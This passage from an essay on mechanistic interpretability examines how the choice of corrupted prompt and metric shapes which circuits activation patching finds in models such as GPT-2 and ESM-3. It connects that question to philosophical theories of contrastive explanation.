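| Head 25.7 | 1.26 | 8.99 | −7.73 |

MLP 24 makes the largest single contribution to the logit for "carte", but it contributes even more to the logit for "lettre". It therefore helps explain why "carte" scores highly, but it reduces the model's preference for "carte" over "lettre". A researcher who traces one logit doesn't have to choose a wrong answer for comparison, but gets an explanation that mixes support for "carte" with support for any plausible noun.

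Researchers make another comparison when they test a graph by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed the sign of a feature's activation. For "36+59=", where the answer is 95, reversing the features for the 6 produced 98, and reversing those for the 9 produced 91. These results show that the features affect the answer, but no actual sum contains a reversed 6, so the hypothesis doesn't predict a particular wrong answer. If the activations were instead replaced with those from "33+59=", it would predict 92. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, lets users set features to any value, so they choose the comparison themselves.

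### Greater-than without the 01 year

*Information Flow Routes* (2024) used a single-run method to measure how much each head contributes in the greater-than task. The heads that mattered for ordinary start years also mattered when the year ended in 01. This is compatible with the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found by patching between these two kinds of sentence, although the paper presents it as a contradiction. The heads can be equally active on 1732 and 1701 while passing on a different number for each, and patching is sensitive to that difference.

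*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a closer comparison. It describes an attribution graph for GPT-2 small on one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The researchers took the 16 features that contributed most to each of the ten most likely answers, then varied the start year and calculated which end years each feature favoured.

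The table describes six of these features. Goodfire didn't patch between 1711 and 1701, so the last column shows what we expect from their descriptions.

| Start years for which it contributes | End years it favours | Would changing 11 to 01 alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost any | After 12, especially after 60 | Hardly |
| Almost any | After about 15 | Hardly |
| 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 | Yes |
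| Only 11 | Around 11 | Yes |
| Odd years | Even years | Probably not |
| Mainly those ending in 1 | Those ending in 2 | Probably not |

The first two features are among the most influential, but changing only the year would probably miss them. They favour late years whether the war began in 11 or 90, so they don't compare anything with the start year. They may be part of why GPT-2 tends to predict larger numbers even when it shouldn't, which patching with 01 can't explain. Patching with 01 would also miss the last two features, because 11 and 01 are both odd and both end in 1. If the start year were 32 instead of 11, the same patch would detect them, provided they are active on only one of the two years.

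This evidence is weaker than a successful patch would be. Goodfire's replacement features reproduce GPT-2 with only 59% token accuracy, and Goodfire doesn't report changing the features in GPT-2 to see whether its answers change. The text that most activates the top feature suggests that the feature does respond to earlier dates, which conflicts with the calculated contributions. Goodfire also warns that using one prompt may have let in irrelevant features, and that combining several might give a cleaner circuit.

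On the 1711 prompt alone, a feature that always favours years after 12 looks the same as one that compares each year with 11. The researchers had to run about 100 prompts with other start years to tell them apart. Attribution graphs and ACC++ therefore let researchers choose the contrast after the search, and can reveal parts that patching with a narrow pair would miss. But to find out which property of the prompt a part responds to, researchers still have to change that property.

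## Do different contrasts find different mechanisms?

Two searches for the circuit behind one behaviour may return different lists of components for several reasons. If they used different corrupted prompts, the two contrasts may trace different variables. If they used different clean prompts, the model may handle those prompts in different ways. The search may also be noisy enough that two runs with the same kinds of prompts would disagree.

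Comparing the lists of connections in two circuits doesn't show whether the circuits contain different mechanisms. Researchers usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. The other 40 in each could form a second mechanism, or they could have little effect on the output.

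A transfer test says more:

1. Search for a circuit under each condition, several times, with fresh samples of prompts.
2. Score every circuit under every condition.
3. For a circuit found under condition *i* and scored under condition *j*, calculate how much worse it does than the circuit found under *j*: loss = *F*(circuit *j*, condition *j*) − *F*(circuit *i*, condition *j*), where *F* is faithfulness.
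4. Compare this loss with the spread of scores across repeated searches under the same condition.

If the loss is no larger than the spread, the two circuits are interchangeable for this purpose, however different they look. If the loss is larger, circuit *i* lacks something that matters under condition *j*. To find out whether the clean or the corrupted prompts cause the loss, the researcher has to change one set and keep the other fixed.

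The toy model, where *m* = 2*p* + *t*, shows what the scores look like when contrasts trace different variables:

| Circuit | Found by flipping | Score when *p* flips | Score when *t* flips | Score when both flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *p* | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | *t* | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| A and B | both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two narrow circuits fail on each other's contrast. The wide circuit passes on every contrast, so a circuit can transfer from a wide contrast to a narrow one even when the reverse fails. The wide circuit's size may also contribute to its scores, because the whole model would also score 1 in every column.

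### One task, four corruptions

The most direct test is in *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), which studied protein language models. These models learn to fill in missing amino acids in a protein, a chain of amino acids usually written as a string of letters. Many proteins contain nearly the same segment twice. The researchers hid one letter in one copy, as in RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG, and left the other copy, KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG, intact elsewhere in the protein. The model can find the missing V by looking at the matching place in the other copy.

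To corrupt the input, they changed only the second copy. They searched for circuits with four kinds of corruption:

| Corruption | Second copy after the change |
|---|---|
| None | KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG |
| Replace each amino acid with its most likely substitute | RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA |
| Replace half of them with their least likely substitutes | KLRHQDWPDGRWPALI |
| Shuffle the order | QLFHYGARFLKLSAVG |
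| Mask everything | 16 mask tokens |

The substitutes come from BLOSUM62, a standard table that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in related proteins. All four corruptions hurt the model's predictions much more than the same change to a segment outside the repeat, so the model relies on the second copy.

The researchers used three kinds of input to the model ESM-3, which were random sequences with an exact repeat, natural proteins with an exact repeat, and natural proteins with a repeat whose two copies differ in places. For each kind of input and each corruption, they ranked the model's heads and MLP layers by attribution patching with averaged gradients, then took the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness.

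Likely substitutes gave the smallest circuits, though for exact repeats the unlikely substitutes gave circuits about as small at the 85% level. The small circuits were largely contained in the larger ones, especially for inexact repeats. When the researchers scored each circuit with the other corruptions, faithfulness stayed comparable, even when they tested small circuits with corruptions that normally produced large ones.

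They also compared individual neurons for inexact repeats. Of the neurons they found with likely substitutes, 83.29% also appeared when they shuffled the second copy instead. For neurons that respond to biological properties, such as a group of chemically similar amino acids, the figure was 73.5%. Some of this mismatch may be sampling noise. In five runs that used likely substitutes and differed only in the random sample, 9,461 neurons appeared at least once but only 3,394 appeared in four or more runs. Heads were much more stable, with 149 out of 180 appearing in at least four runs.

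Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of corruption affects how compact the circuit is more than which mechanism it contains. The transfer scores support this, more convincingly because the small circuits passed. A large circuit could pass by including extra components for each corruption, but a small circuit that lies mostly inside the others can contain few of these.

The test could also have come out differently. When the researchers kept the likely substitutes and changed the kind of protein instead, circuits for exact repeats did not fully recover the model's performance on inexact ones. The circuit for inexact repeats, by contrast, scored above 1 on both kinds of exact repeat. (One small impurity remains in the comparison of corruptions. The researchers kept only sequences where the corruption changed the model's prediction, so the four samples may not have been quite the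 same.)

### Why this doesn't contradict the IOI results

All four corruptions destroy the match between the two copies, so a component that detects the match, or that copies the V from the matching place, should change its activation under all of them. The corruptions differ in what else they change. Shuffling keeps the same amino acids but puts them in the wrong places, while likely substitutes keep much of the chemistry. Components that respond only to the broad chemical type of an amino acid would change less under likely substitutes, which may be why those gave smaller circuits.

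The IOI contrasts that gave different results did not all destroy the same variable. For example, one induction head looked important with ABC prompts, which remove the repetition, but not with prompts that keep a repeated name.

A comparable experiment on proteins would need a corruption that keeps the match but changes the answer, such as replacing only the V in the second copy. The model should still find the matching place, so patching should mainly reveal the components that carry the letter found there. The researchers tried something close to this when they changed about a fifth of the second copy, to KLRHQLSYYGIAFSLG. Most of the letters still match, and the V has become an I. This version had less effect on the predictions, and they didn't include it in the comparison of circuits.

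### Other comparisons of contrasts

*Beyond Patching* states that different counterfactual designs for one task can produce systematically different circuits. It cites two papers for this, including Franco and colleagues' work on prompt-specific circuits. But their tracing method uses no counterfactual prompt, so the differences they found come from the clean prompts.

A closer test appears in work on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, look for pairs of features in different layers that are active together more often on target prompts, such as toxic ones, than on a contrasting set. The difference in frequency decides which pairs enter the circuit:

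score = (share of target prompts where both are active) − (share of contrasting prompts where both are active)

The two features must also point in similar directions. The steering vector for each layer is the average direction of the chosen features in that layer. The search doesn't patch any activations, but its score resembles a patch in that a pair equally common in both sets gets zero.

The researchers kept the target prompts for Gemma-2-2B fixed and changed the contrasting set. They measured each circuit's overlap with the original one and how far steering reduced the behaviour:

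| Contrasting set | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.070 |
| New sample from the same source | 0.818 | 0.191 | 0.200 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.364 | 0.170 | 0 | 0 |
| General web text | 0.071 | 0.118 | 0 | 0 |

For toxicity, using web text produced a circuit with almost none of the original connections. Steering still worked fairly well, though the reduction in toxicity fell from 0.167 to 0.118. That fall may be real, because two runs that resampled both sets of prompts gave reductions within about 0.011 of their average, but two runs is very few.

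Sycophancy here means agreeing with the opinion a user has expressed, and the target prompts are multiple-choice questions. Wikipedia and web text don't contain such questions, so they differ from the target prompts in format as well as in sycophancy. Saadatinia and colleagues say this is why the method failed with those sets. But the reduction also fell from 0.070 to 0.014 with a new sample of multiple-choice questions, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

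This experiment varies only the contrast, and the contrasts for sycophancy probably isolate different variables. However, the researchers tested all the circuits by steering the model, which can change a behaviour without using the features that normally produce it. They didn't test whether each circuit explains the differences in the other contrasts.

Another approach is to find one circuit and then use several contrasts to learn what its connections carry. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) did this for prompts that teach a task by example, such as a list of countries with their capitals followed by a new country. They first used a corrupted prompt, with random words in place of all the countries and capitals, to find which positions in the prompt need to pass information to which others.

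Within that circuit, they then replaced the activations carried by the connections from the example capitals to the end of the prompt. The model still answered correctly when the replacements came from other correct country–capital pairs, but performance largely collapsed when they came from mismatched pairs. These connections therefore carry the relation between country and capital, but not which countries and capitals appeared. A contrast that only replaced correct pairs with other correct pairs would have missed these connections.

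Bakalova and colleagues also found that they could leave the punctuation between a country and its capital out of the circuit. Cho and colleagues had earlier found that setting the corresponding connections to zero hurt performance. Bakalova and colleagues' corrupted prompts kept the punctuation, so patching preserved any signal that the text follows a template, while zeroing would have removed it. The two groups also used different templates, one of which had a word in place of the punctuation, so the contrast may not be the only reason their results differ.

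The multiple-choice experiments in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* also apply two contrasts to the same clean questions. But the researchers chose beforehand which activations to patch, so the scores don't show whether the two contrasts would have led a search to different circuits.

### Changing the clean prompts instead

Two studies from 2026 ran larger transfer tests, but they changed the clean prompts. Such tests can show whether the model handles some inputs differently and how noisy the search is, but not what happens when the same clean prompts are paired with different corrupted prompts.

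Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence like "A B C D ... A B C" and has to continue with D. They grouped words into four bands, from rare to common, by their frequency in the models' training data. Four conditions each used one band, and a fifth mixed them. In every condition the corrupted prompt replaced the second "A B C" with random words from the same band, so the contrast always removed the repetition. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

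Circuits differed both between bands and between repeated searches in the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 between repeated searches in one band and 0.366 between searches in different bands. This gap is statistically reliable but tiny compared with the disagreement between repeats. Of the connections that appeared in only one band, 87% to 93% were found in just one of the three searches.

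Those connections also weren't specialised for their band. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them to the connections shared by all five conditions raised accuracy almost as much on the other bands (0.733) as on their own (0.756). The researchers got nearly the same accuracy without them by using every connection that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. This larger shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

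The strict core, meaning the connections shared by all five conditions, recovered only 13.7% of circuit performance in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 71.4% in the smallest model. If a model has several routes that do the same job, each search may keep a different one, and then none of them appears in every circuit. A researcher who looked only at the strict core would conclude that the bands have little in common.

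In one result that fits less neatly, circuits found on rarer words in Pythia-1.4B got 92.1% of the prompts with more common words right, but circuits found on more common words got only 71.7% right on rarer ones. By contrast, testing a circuit on a fresh sample from its own frequency band changed accuracy by less than 2% on average. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the smaller ones. That would mean the circuits for more common words are incomplete rather than using another mechanism. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models, which is also evidence against a general difference between rare and common words.

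The researchers checked that their tests could detect separate mechanisms when they exist. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, they confirmed that copying and recall used different groups of components. The circuits for the two cues in these models differed in both structure and function.

They also scored only the connections the search had selected, because keeping whole components could inflate the scores so much that almost any pair of circuits would appear to transfer.

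Rai and colleagues changed the clean prompts more drastically and found more failures. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, differing in wording, complexity or subject matter, and searched for a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They counted a transfer as a failure if the loss was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

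How often transfer failed depended heavily on the task. For repeated-sequence completion, all nine pairs transferred both ways, which agrees with the copying results in Pythia. For IOI, where the variants included passive sentences and sentences with three people, only 3 of 21 pairs did. In the entity task, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what a given box contains. A circuit that Qwen2.5-7B uses for the first object on the list scored 0.93 on questions about that object but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

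Overlap would have predicted these outcomes poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

Some of the failures could still be noise. Resampling the test prompts shows how much one circuit's score varies, but not how much a new search would change the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes one source of such changes. The usual averaged-gradient method multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the path from corrupted to clean input. If the activation changes mostly early in the path, the gradient there should count for more. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and by 1 in the second half, where it is 0. The usual method gives 4 × 1 = 4, while calculating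 each half separately and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6.

With the second calculation, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before, and often more, but differences between sentence templates remained. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Circuits with little overlap can still be equivalent, as in Pythia, so this result needs a transfer test before it counts as evidence of two mechanisms.

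The variants in the study by Rai and colleagues also need their own corrupted prompts, so the contrast may have changed along with the clean prompt. If a circuit fails to transfer to a variant, either change could be the cause.

### A good score can hide two mechanisms

Passing the test in every condition doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing prompts from two unrelated tasks and searching for a single circuit. The table gives faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B for circuits containing 5% of the model's connections:

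| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on the entity task |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| The entity task | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two rows show that neither task's circuit works for the other task. The mixed circuit does well on both because it combines the two circuits. It shares 15% of its connections with the addition circuit alone, 55% with the entity circuit alone and 28% with both, and the remaining 2% are new.

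Similarly, if a researcher pools two contrasts, one that changes the name and one that changes the position, the search may return a single circuit that scores well on both. That circuit would resemble the one with A and B in the toy model, and the researcher couldn't tell from its scores alone that its parts track different variables.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that would directly show whether different contrasts find different mechanisms. It would use the same clean prompts throughout, search for circuits with contrasts that target different variables, repeat each search on fresh samples, and score every circuit with every contrast. Pomerants and colleagues did most of this, but their corruptions all targeted one variable. The BlackboxNLP shared task couldn't include such an experiment because each input came with a fixed counterfactual.

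IOI would be a natural place to start. One contrast could replace Mary and John with two new names but keep the repetition and its position, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". The other could use an ABC prompt, which changes the names and also removes the repetition. Neither corrupted sentence favours Mary over John, so the faithfulness formula works for both.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest what to expect. When they patched the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with new names in the same places, the effect was small, so a search with this contrast should mostly leave those heads out. With an ABC prompt as filler, the omitted heads would no longer signal which name repeats. The likely pattern is therefore one-way transfer:

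| Circuit found with | Scored with new names in the same places | Scored with ABC prompts |
|---|---|---|
| New names in the same places | High | Much lower |
| ABC prompts | High | High |

The size of the loss is harder to predict. Both searches should find the S-inhibition heads, because these carry both the name and the position, and both should also find the name movers. The two lists of heads could therefore overlap a lot even if one circuit fails on the other's contrast. Repeating each search about five times, at matched circuit sizes, would show whether the loss is larger than the variation between repeats.

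Multiple-choice questions would allow a second test in larger models. Relabeling the options changes the right answer's letter but not its place in the list, while reordering the options under fixed letters changes both. The correct letter changes in each case, so the same scoring would work. A circuit found by relabeling should miss components that track only the option's place, and scoring that circuit on reordered options would show how much those components matter.

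## In what sense do circuits from different contrasts answer different questions?

If one researcher studies IOI with ABC prompts and another uses prompts that change the names but keep the repetition, they may find different circuits without either making a mistake. Philosophers of science recognize the same situation in ordinary why-questions, where two people can give different correct explanations of the same event because they have different alternatives in mind.

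### Why did Adam eat the apple?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) shows in *The Scientific Image* that the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" changes with the word that is stressed. Someone who stresses *apple* wants to know why Adam chose it over the other fruit in the garden. Someone who stresses *eat* may want to know why he didn't hand it back to Eve. Someone who stresses *Adam* wants to know why he was the one who ate it. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the second question but not to the first, since another fruit would have filled him just as well.

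Van Fraassen concludes that a why-question has the form "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is a set of alternatives called the contrast class. Speakers seldom state the contrast class because the context usually makes it clear. When it doesn't, the listener can answer a different question from the one the speaker meant. In Alan Garfinkel's 1981 example, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks and not other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robs anything at all.

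Another of van Fraassen's examples is closer to patching. A town's mayor has paresis, a brain disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If his mother asks why he has it when her other sons don't, the answer is his untreated syphilis. But if everyone at his country club also had untreated syphilis, and a fellow member asks why only the mayor got paresis, syphilis is still a cause of his disease but no longer explains the difference. Similarly, a duplicate token head can help GPT-2 find "Mary" and yet explain almost nothing about the difference between two prompts that repeat a name in the same place.

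### The cause that made the difference

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, calls the alternative to the actual event the foil. He proposes that a good answer cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year. It can't explain why India had a famine and other countries didn't if those countries had the same drought. India's failure to store food might explain that, provided the other countries did store some.

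Lipton models this on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that share every plausible cause except one. A narrow pair of prompts comes close to this. Lipton admits that real cases usually differ in several causes at once, and leaves open how to treat them. Patching helps in such cases because a researcher can swap one component at a time. But the S-inhibition heads, for example, carry both the repeated name and its position, so swapping their outputs between prompts that differ in both can't separate the two.

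Asking why an event happened leaves open what would have been different if it hadn't, which is another reason to name a specific foil. According to Lipton, we would ideally compare a case with itself as it would have been if the effect had not occurred, but that alternative is hard to determine. If a match had not lit, for example, it is unclear whether anyone would still have struck it. The same problem arises with GPT-2's answer. If the model had not favoured "Mary", the sentence might have had Mary giving the drink, been about Alice, or been a line from a recipe. Each of these is a possible corrupted prompt, and by picking one, the researcher settles what would have been different.

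### One output, several questions

Suppose GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Here are three things a researcher might want to know about that one word, with a prompt pair and metric for each:

| Question | Corrupted sentence | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Why "Mary" rather than "John"? | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Score of "Mary" minus score of "John" |
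| Why "Mary" rather than some other name, such as "Alice"? | When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Score of "Mary" minus score of "Alice" |
| Why a name rather than "the"? | When Mary and John went to the store, John took a drink from | Average score of several names minus score of "the" |

The last pair is only a suggestion. A researcher would first have to check that GPT-2 predicts "the" more strongly after "took a drink from" than after "gave a drink to".

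Someone might reject all three contrasts and ask simply why the model produced "Mary", but philosophers disagree about whether such a question makes sense. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* reviews the argument that we can wonder why a piece of copper burned green without wondering why it didn't burn red. One reply is that we are then asking why it burned green rather than not green, but critics say that "rather than not green" adds nothing and is included only to save the contrastive theory.

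A language model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit changes nothing. We therefore can't learn anything about the output from a single logit without comparing it with others. Even the plain question "Why 'Mary'?" involves comparing "Mary" with every other token in the vocabulary. Adding "rather than 'John'" narrows the comparison to one token, which matters a great deal because, on average, "Mary" has roughly even odds against all other tokens together but about 35 to 1 against "John" alone.

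The logit difference also fits one of the analyses in Shan's survey, which comes from Christopher Hitchcock. On this view, to explain why P rather than Q is to explain why P, given that one of the two happened. If *d* is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", then

probability of "Mary", given "Mary" or "John" = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to a 97% probability of choosing Mary, given that the model chooses one of the two names. A researcher who uses the logit difference in effect assumes that the model will choose one of these names and asks why it chooses Mary. Hitchcock treats the contrast as an ordinary question with an extra assumption. Shan doubts that this removes the contrast, because the assumption must still specify the alternatives.

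Temple (1988) argues in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* that the plain and contrastive readings of a why-question can and should be equivalent. Lipton objects to this kind of view partly because a good explanation can stop working when the foil changes. If Johnson runs unusually well at high altitude and Christie doesn't, the altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie in a mountain race, but it won't explain why Johnson beat Williams if Williams runs just as well at that altitude.

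Lipton's point holds for language models too. In the French sentence that Franco and colleagues traced, MLP 24 helps explain why "carte" scored highly but not why it scored higher than "lettre". Any claim that the two readings are equivalent would have to account for this difference.

### A patch has two contrasts

So far, the alternatives have mostly been alternatives to the effect, such as "John" instead of "Mary". The corrupted prompt adds an alternative to the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes theories that contrast the effect with alternatives, theories that contrast the cause with alternatives, and a theory by Jonathan Schaffer that does both. Weber and De Bal quote Schaffer's 2005 formulation, "c rather than C\* causes e rather than E\*", where C\* and E\* are sets of alternatives.

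Philosophers dispute whether all causation has this form, but a patching experiment has it by design. For noising in the IOI task, the four places are:

- **c:** the component has the activation it had on the clean prompt
- **C\*:** it has the activation from the corrupted prompt instead
- **e:** the model favours "Mary"
- **E\*:** it favours the foil in the metric, such as "John"

The researcher chooses C\* by writing the corrupted prompt and E\* by choosing the metric. A small invented model shows what each choice does. It has three components:

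- The copier adds 4 to the score of the name that isn't repeated.
- The suppressor takes 3 from the score of the repeated name.
- The booster adds 5 to every name's score when the sentence calls for a name.

On the clean sentence, "Mary" scores 9, "John" 2, "Alice" 5 and "the" 0. Noising each component with activations from the three corrupted sentences has the following effects. The last column uses the average score of the three names.

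| Corrupted sentence | "Mary" minus "John" | "Mary" minus "Alice" | Names minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and John ... John gave a drink to | Copier −4 | Copier −8 | None |
| Mary and John ... Mary gave a drink to | Copier −8, suppressor −6 | Copier −4, suppressor −3 | None |
| Mary and John ... John took a drink from | None | None | Booster −5 |

In the first column, the foil is always "John", and the clean prompt and metric stay the same. Only the corrupted prompt changes, yet the search finds the copier alone, then the copier and the suppressor, then nothing. The corrupted prompt determines which components can show an effect, and the metric determines which of those effects are visible and how large they look. For example, replacing Mary with Alice makes the copier support "Alice" instead of "Mary". With "John" as the foil, the metric counts only the lost support for "Mary", but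 with "Alice" as the foil it also counts the added support for "Alice", so the effect looks twice as large.

The contrast between prompts doesn't have to match the contrast between answers. In the usual IOI experiment, the metric compares "Mary" with "John", but the corrupted prompt is about three other people, so the model has no reason to answer "John" to it. Wang and colleagues' path patching therefore explains why a sentence that repeats John's name, rather than one with three unrelated names, leads GPT-2 to favour "Mary" over "John". Why the model favours "Mary" when John gives the drink and "John" when Mary does is a different question, though people would describe an answer to either as explaining why it says "Mary" rather than "John".

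Schaffer's form also draws attention to the heads' activations, which a circuit diagram tends to hide. The diagram lists heads, but the same heads are present on both prompts, and their activations differ. A name mover that copies "Mary" on the clean prompt copies "John" when Mary gives the drink. So the difference in the head's output between the two prompts explains the choice between the names, and the head's existence doesn't.

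Two circuits can therefore contain the same heads and still answer different questions. The S-inhibition heads should appear both in a search that changes the repeated name and in one that changes only its position, but the researcher would learn about a different signal from each search.

### When do two circuits really disagree?

Suppose one search replaces the names but keeps the repetition in place, and the resulting circuit leaves out the duplicate token heads. A second search uses ABC prompts, and its circuit includes them. These results are compatible. The first shows that the heads respond little to which names are in the sentence, and the second shows that they respond to whether and where a name repeats. A contradiction arises only if the first result is reported without its contrast, as a finding that the duplicate token heads play no part in IOI, which the second result shows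 is false.

Neither list is "the IOI circuit" without further description, because *IOI* specifies a kind of sentence and a right answer but not the alternative cause or the foil. Two researchers' results conflict only if they use the same kind of sentence, right answer, alternative cause and foil, swap the same parts in the same direction, and still report different effects. In that case, at least one of them has made a mistake or had an unlucky sample.

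*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) uses patching to study how language models read computer code. It lists several choices that can change the result: the source and destination prompts, the construction of the contrast, the size of the patched parts and the metric. On its reading, Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching gives evidence of a causal contribution under a specified setup, not a complete explanation of the model's algorithm.

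The size of the patched parts corresponds to what van Fraassen calls the relevance relation. In his theory, a why-question has this relation as well as a contrast class, and it determines what kind of factor can serve as an answer. If a father asks why the porch light is on, he probably wants to hear that the family is expecting company. If he and his son are rewiring the house, he may want to know whether current is reaching the bulb through the switch. In both cases, the alternative is that the light is off. Likewise, one researcher may explain GPT-2's preference for "Mary" in terms of heads and another in terms of single neurons, even with the same prompts and metric. Their circuits would have no parts in common, but that would be no reason to think one of them is wrong.

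However, different questions can have the same answer, so the number of distinct circuits is not a reliable count of the questions. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* allows that "because he was hungry" may answer two of its four versions of the question about Adam. Similarly, the four corruptions that Pomerants and colleagues compared in protein models were defined differently but mostly identified the same mechanism.

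Circuits can also differ when the question stays the same, as they did when Makou and colleagues repeated a search. A difference between two circuits is therefore a reason to ask whether their contrasts differed in a way that matters, and answering that requires a test such as transfer.

### But doesn't the model run only one computation?

GPT-2 carries out one fixed series of calculations on any given sentence. A realist about explanation will therefore object that circuits from different contrasts show different parts of that one process, and that a full account of it should predict the result of every contrast.

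David Lewis gives the philosophical version of this view in *Causal Explanation* (1986). He holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. People who single out different causes needn't disagree, because each has picked the part that matters for some purpose. But the crash has only one causal history, and Lewis is willing to call the complete truth about it "the whole explanation", though he doubts that anyone could ever know or convey so much.

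Lewis's view is more attractive for neural networks than for car crashes. The causes of a crash stretch back indefinitely, but a run of GPT-2 small begins with the prompt and the weights and ends 12 layers later, and a researcher can record every number in between. Some interpretability researchers have aims consistent with this view. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. "Ontic" means roughly that the explanation refers to things that really exist in the model, and a causal-mechanistic explanation covers the process from end to end. By that standard, a circuit that omits whatever the clean and corrupted prompts have in common covers only part of the process.

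Van Fraassen considers a similar objection, that an omniscient being would have the complete explanation of everything. He replies that such a being would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but that this information becomes an explanation only when someone wants to know why one thing happened instead of another.

Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 small can learn the result of any patch, for any prompts and metric, by running it. But people had copies for years before Wang and colleagues worked out how the model picks "Mary", so a complete record of patch results can't be what we were missing.

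The realist can answer that they want an accurate description short enough to understand, not a list of numbers. But a short description of GPT-2 has to leave out most of the model, and we still need a contrast to decide what to leave out. A description of how GPT-2 chooses between "Mary" and "John" can omit whatever makes a name likely in the first place, unless it also has to explain why a name is likely.

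A different compromise, which Shan attributes to Victor Gijsbers, treats each contrastive explanation as a fragment of one full explanation. Researchers could then perhaps approach the full explanation by patching with more and more prompt pairs and adding up the results. Shan worries that nobody ever has the full explanation, so the category of full explanations is empty. Patching also faces a more specific obstacle, because the results from different pairs don't simply add up.

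*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out how much a researcher can miss by patching one place at a time. Suppose the metric depends on two activations, *x* and *y*, which we measure as changes from their normal values, and suppose it can contain any term up to the third power. There are ten such terms:

1, *x*, *y*, *x*², *y*², *x*³, *y*³, *xy*, *x*²*y*, *xy*²

While the researcher patches *x*, *y* stays at zero, and the other way round. The last three terms are then always zero, so no number of single patches can reveal them. That is 30% of the possibilities. With five activations, the hidden terms are 40 out of 56, or 71.4%. (These figures are for idealised connections that combine their inputs as a weighted sum, and a real network needn't contain every possible term.)

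The paper also looked for such interactions in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models. In 171 of them, the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as visible when the researchers patched both places together. The paper proposes measuring a head's effect with and without a change to another part of the model, to see whether the effect carries over. This takes four runs instead of two. So even with one pair of prompts and one metric, a complete list of single-patch results may not predict the result of making two patches together. Patching alone gives only the results of the swaps someone has tried, and any account that goes beyond them is the researcher's hypothesis.

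The realist is right that such hypotheses are worth having, and that one that predicts the results of new contrasts is better than a list of old results. Wang and colleagues' two signals are a small example. Their effects nearly add, so the three measurements with the original position, plus the one that inverts the position but keeps the name, would have been enough to predict the other two logit differences to within 0.4.

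The objection is also right that the answers don't depend on what a researcher would like to find. Researchers choose the prompts and metric to suit their interests, but once those are fixed, the effect of a patch is a fact about the model. Because all the results come from one model, they have to be consistent. If a proposed algorithm for IOI fits one contrast but fails on another that it should cover, the researcher can't defend it by saying that the second experiment tested something else.

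The hard part is deciding which prompts an algorithm should cover. Wang and colleagues' three-step procedure has no name to output when Mary's name is also repeated, yet GPT-2 still usually prefers "Mary". A realist would count that as an error in the account of how the model identifies indirect objects. Someone who ties the account to the original contrast would say that it was only about sentences in which one name repeats. Both descriptions fit the evidence, and the choice depends on how general a claim the researchers made. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field should examine its own concepts and explanatory strategies, with philosophers as continuing partners. For circuits, one practical step would be to state the intended range of prompts before running the search, so that it is clear whether a later failure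 counts against the account or falls outside its scope.
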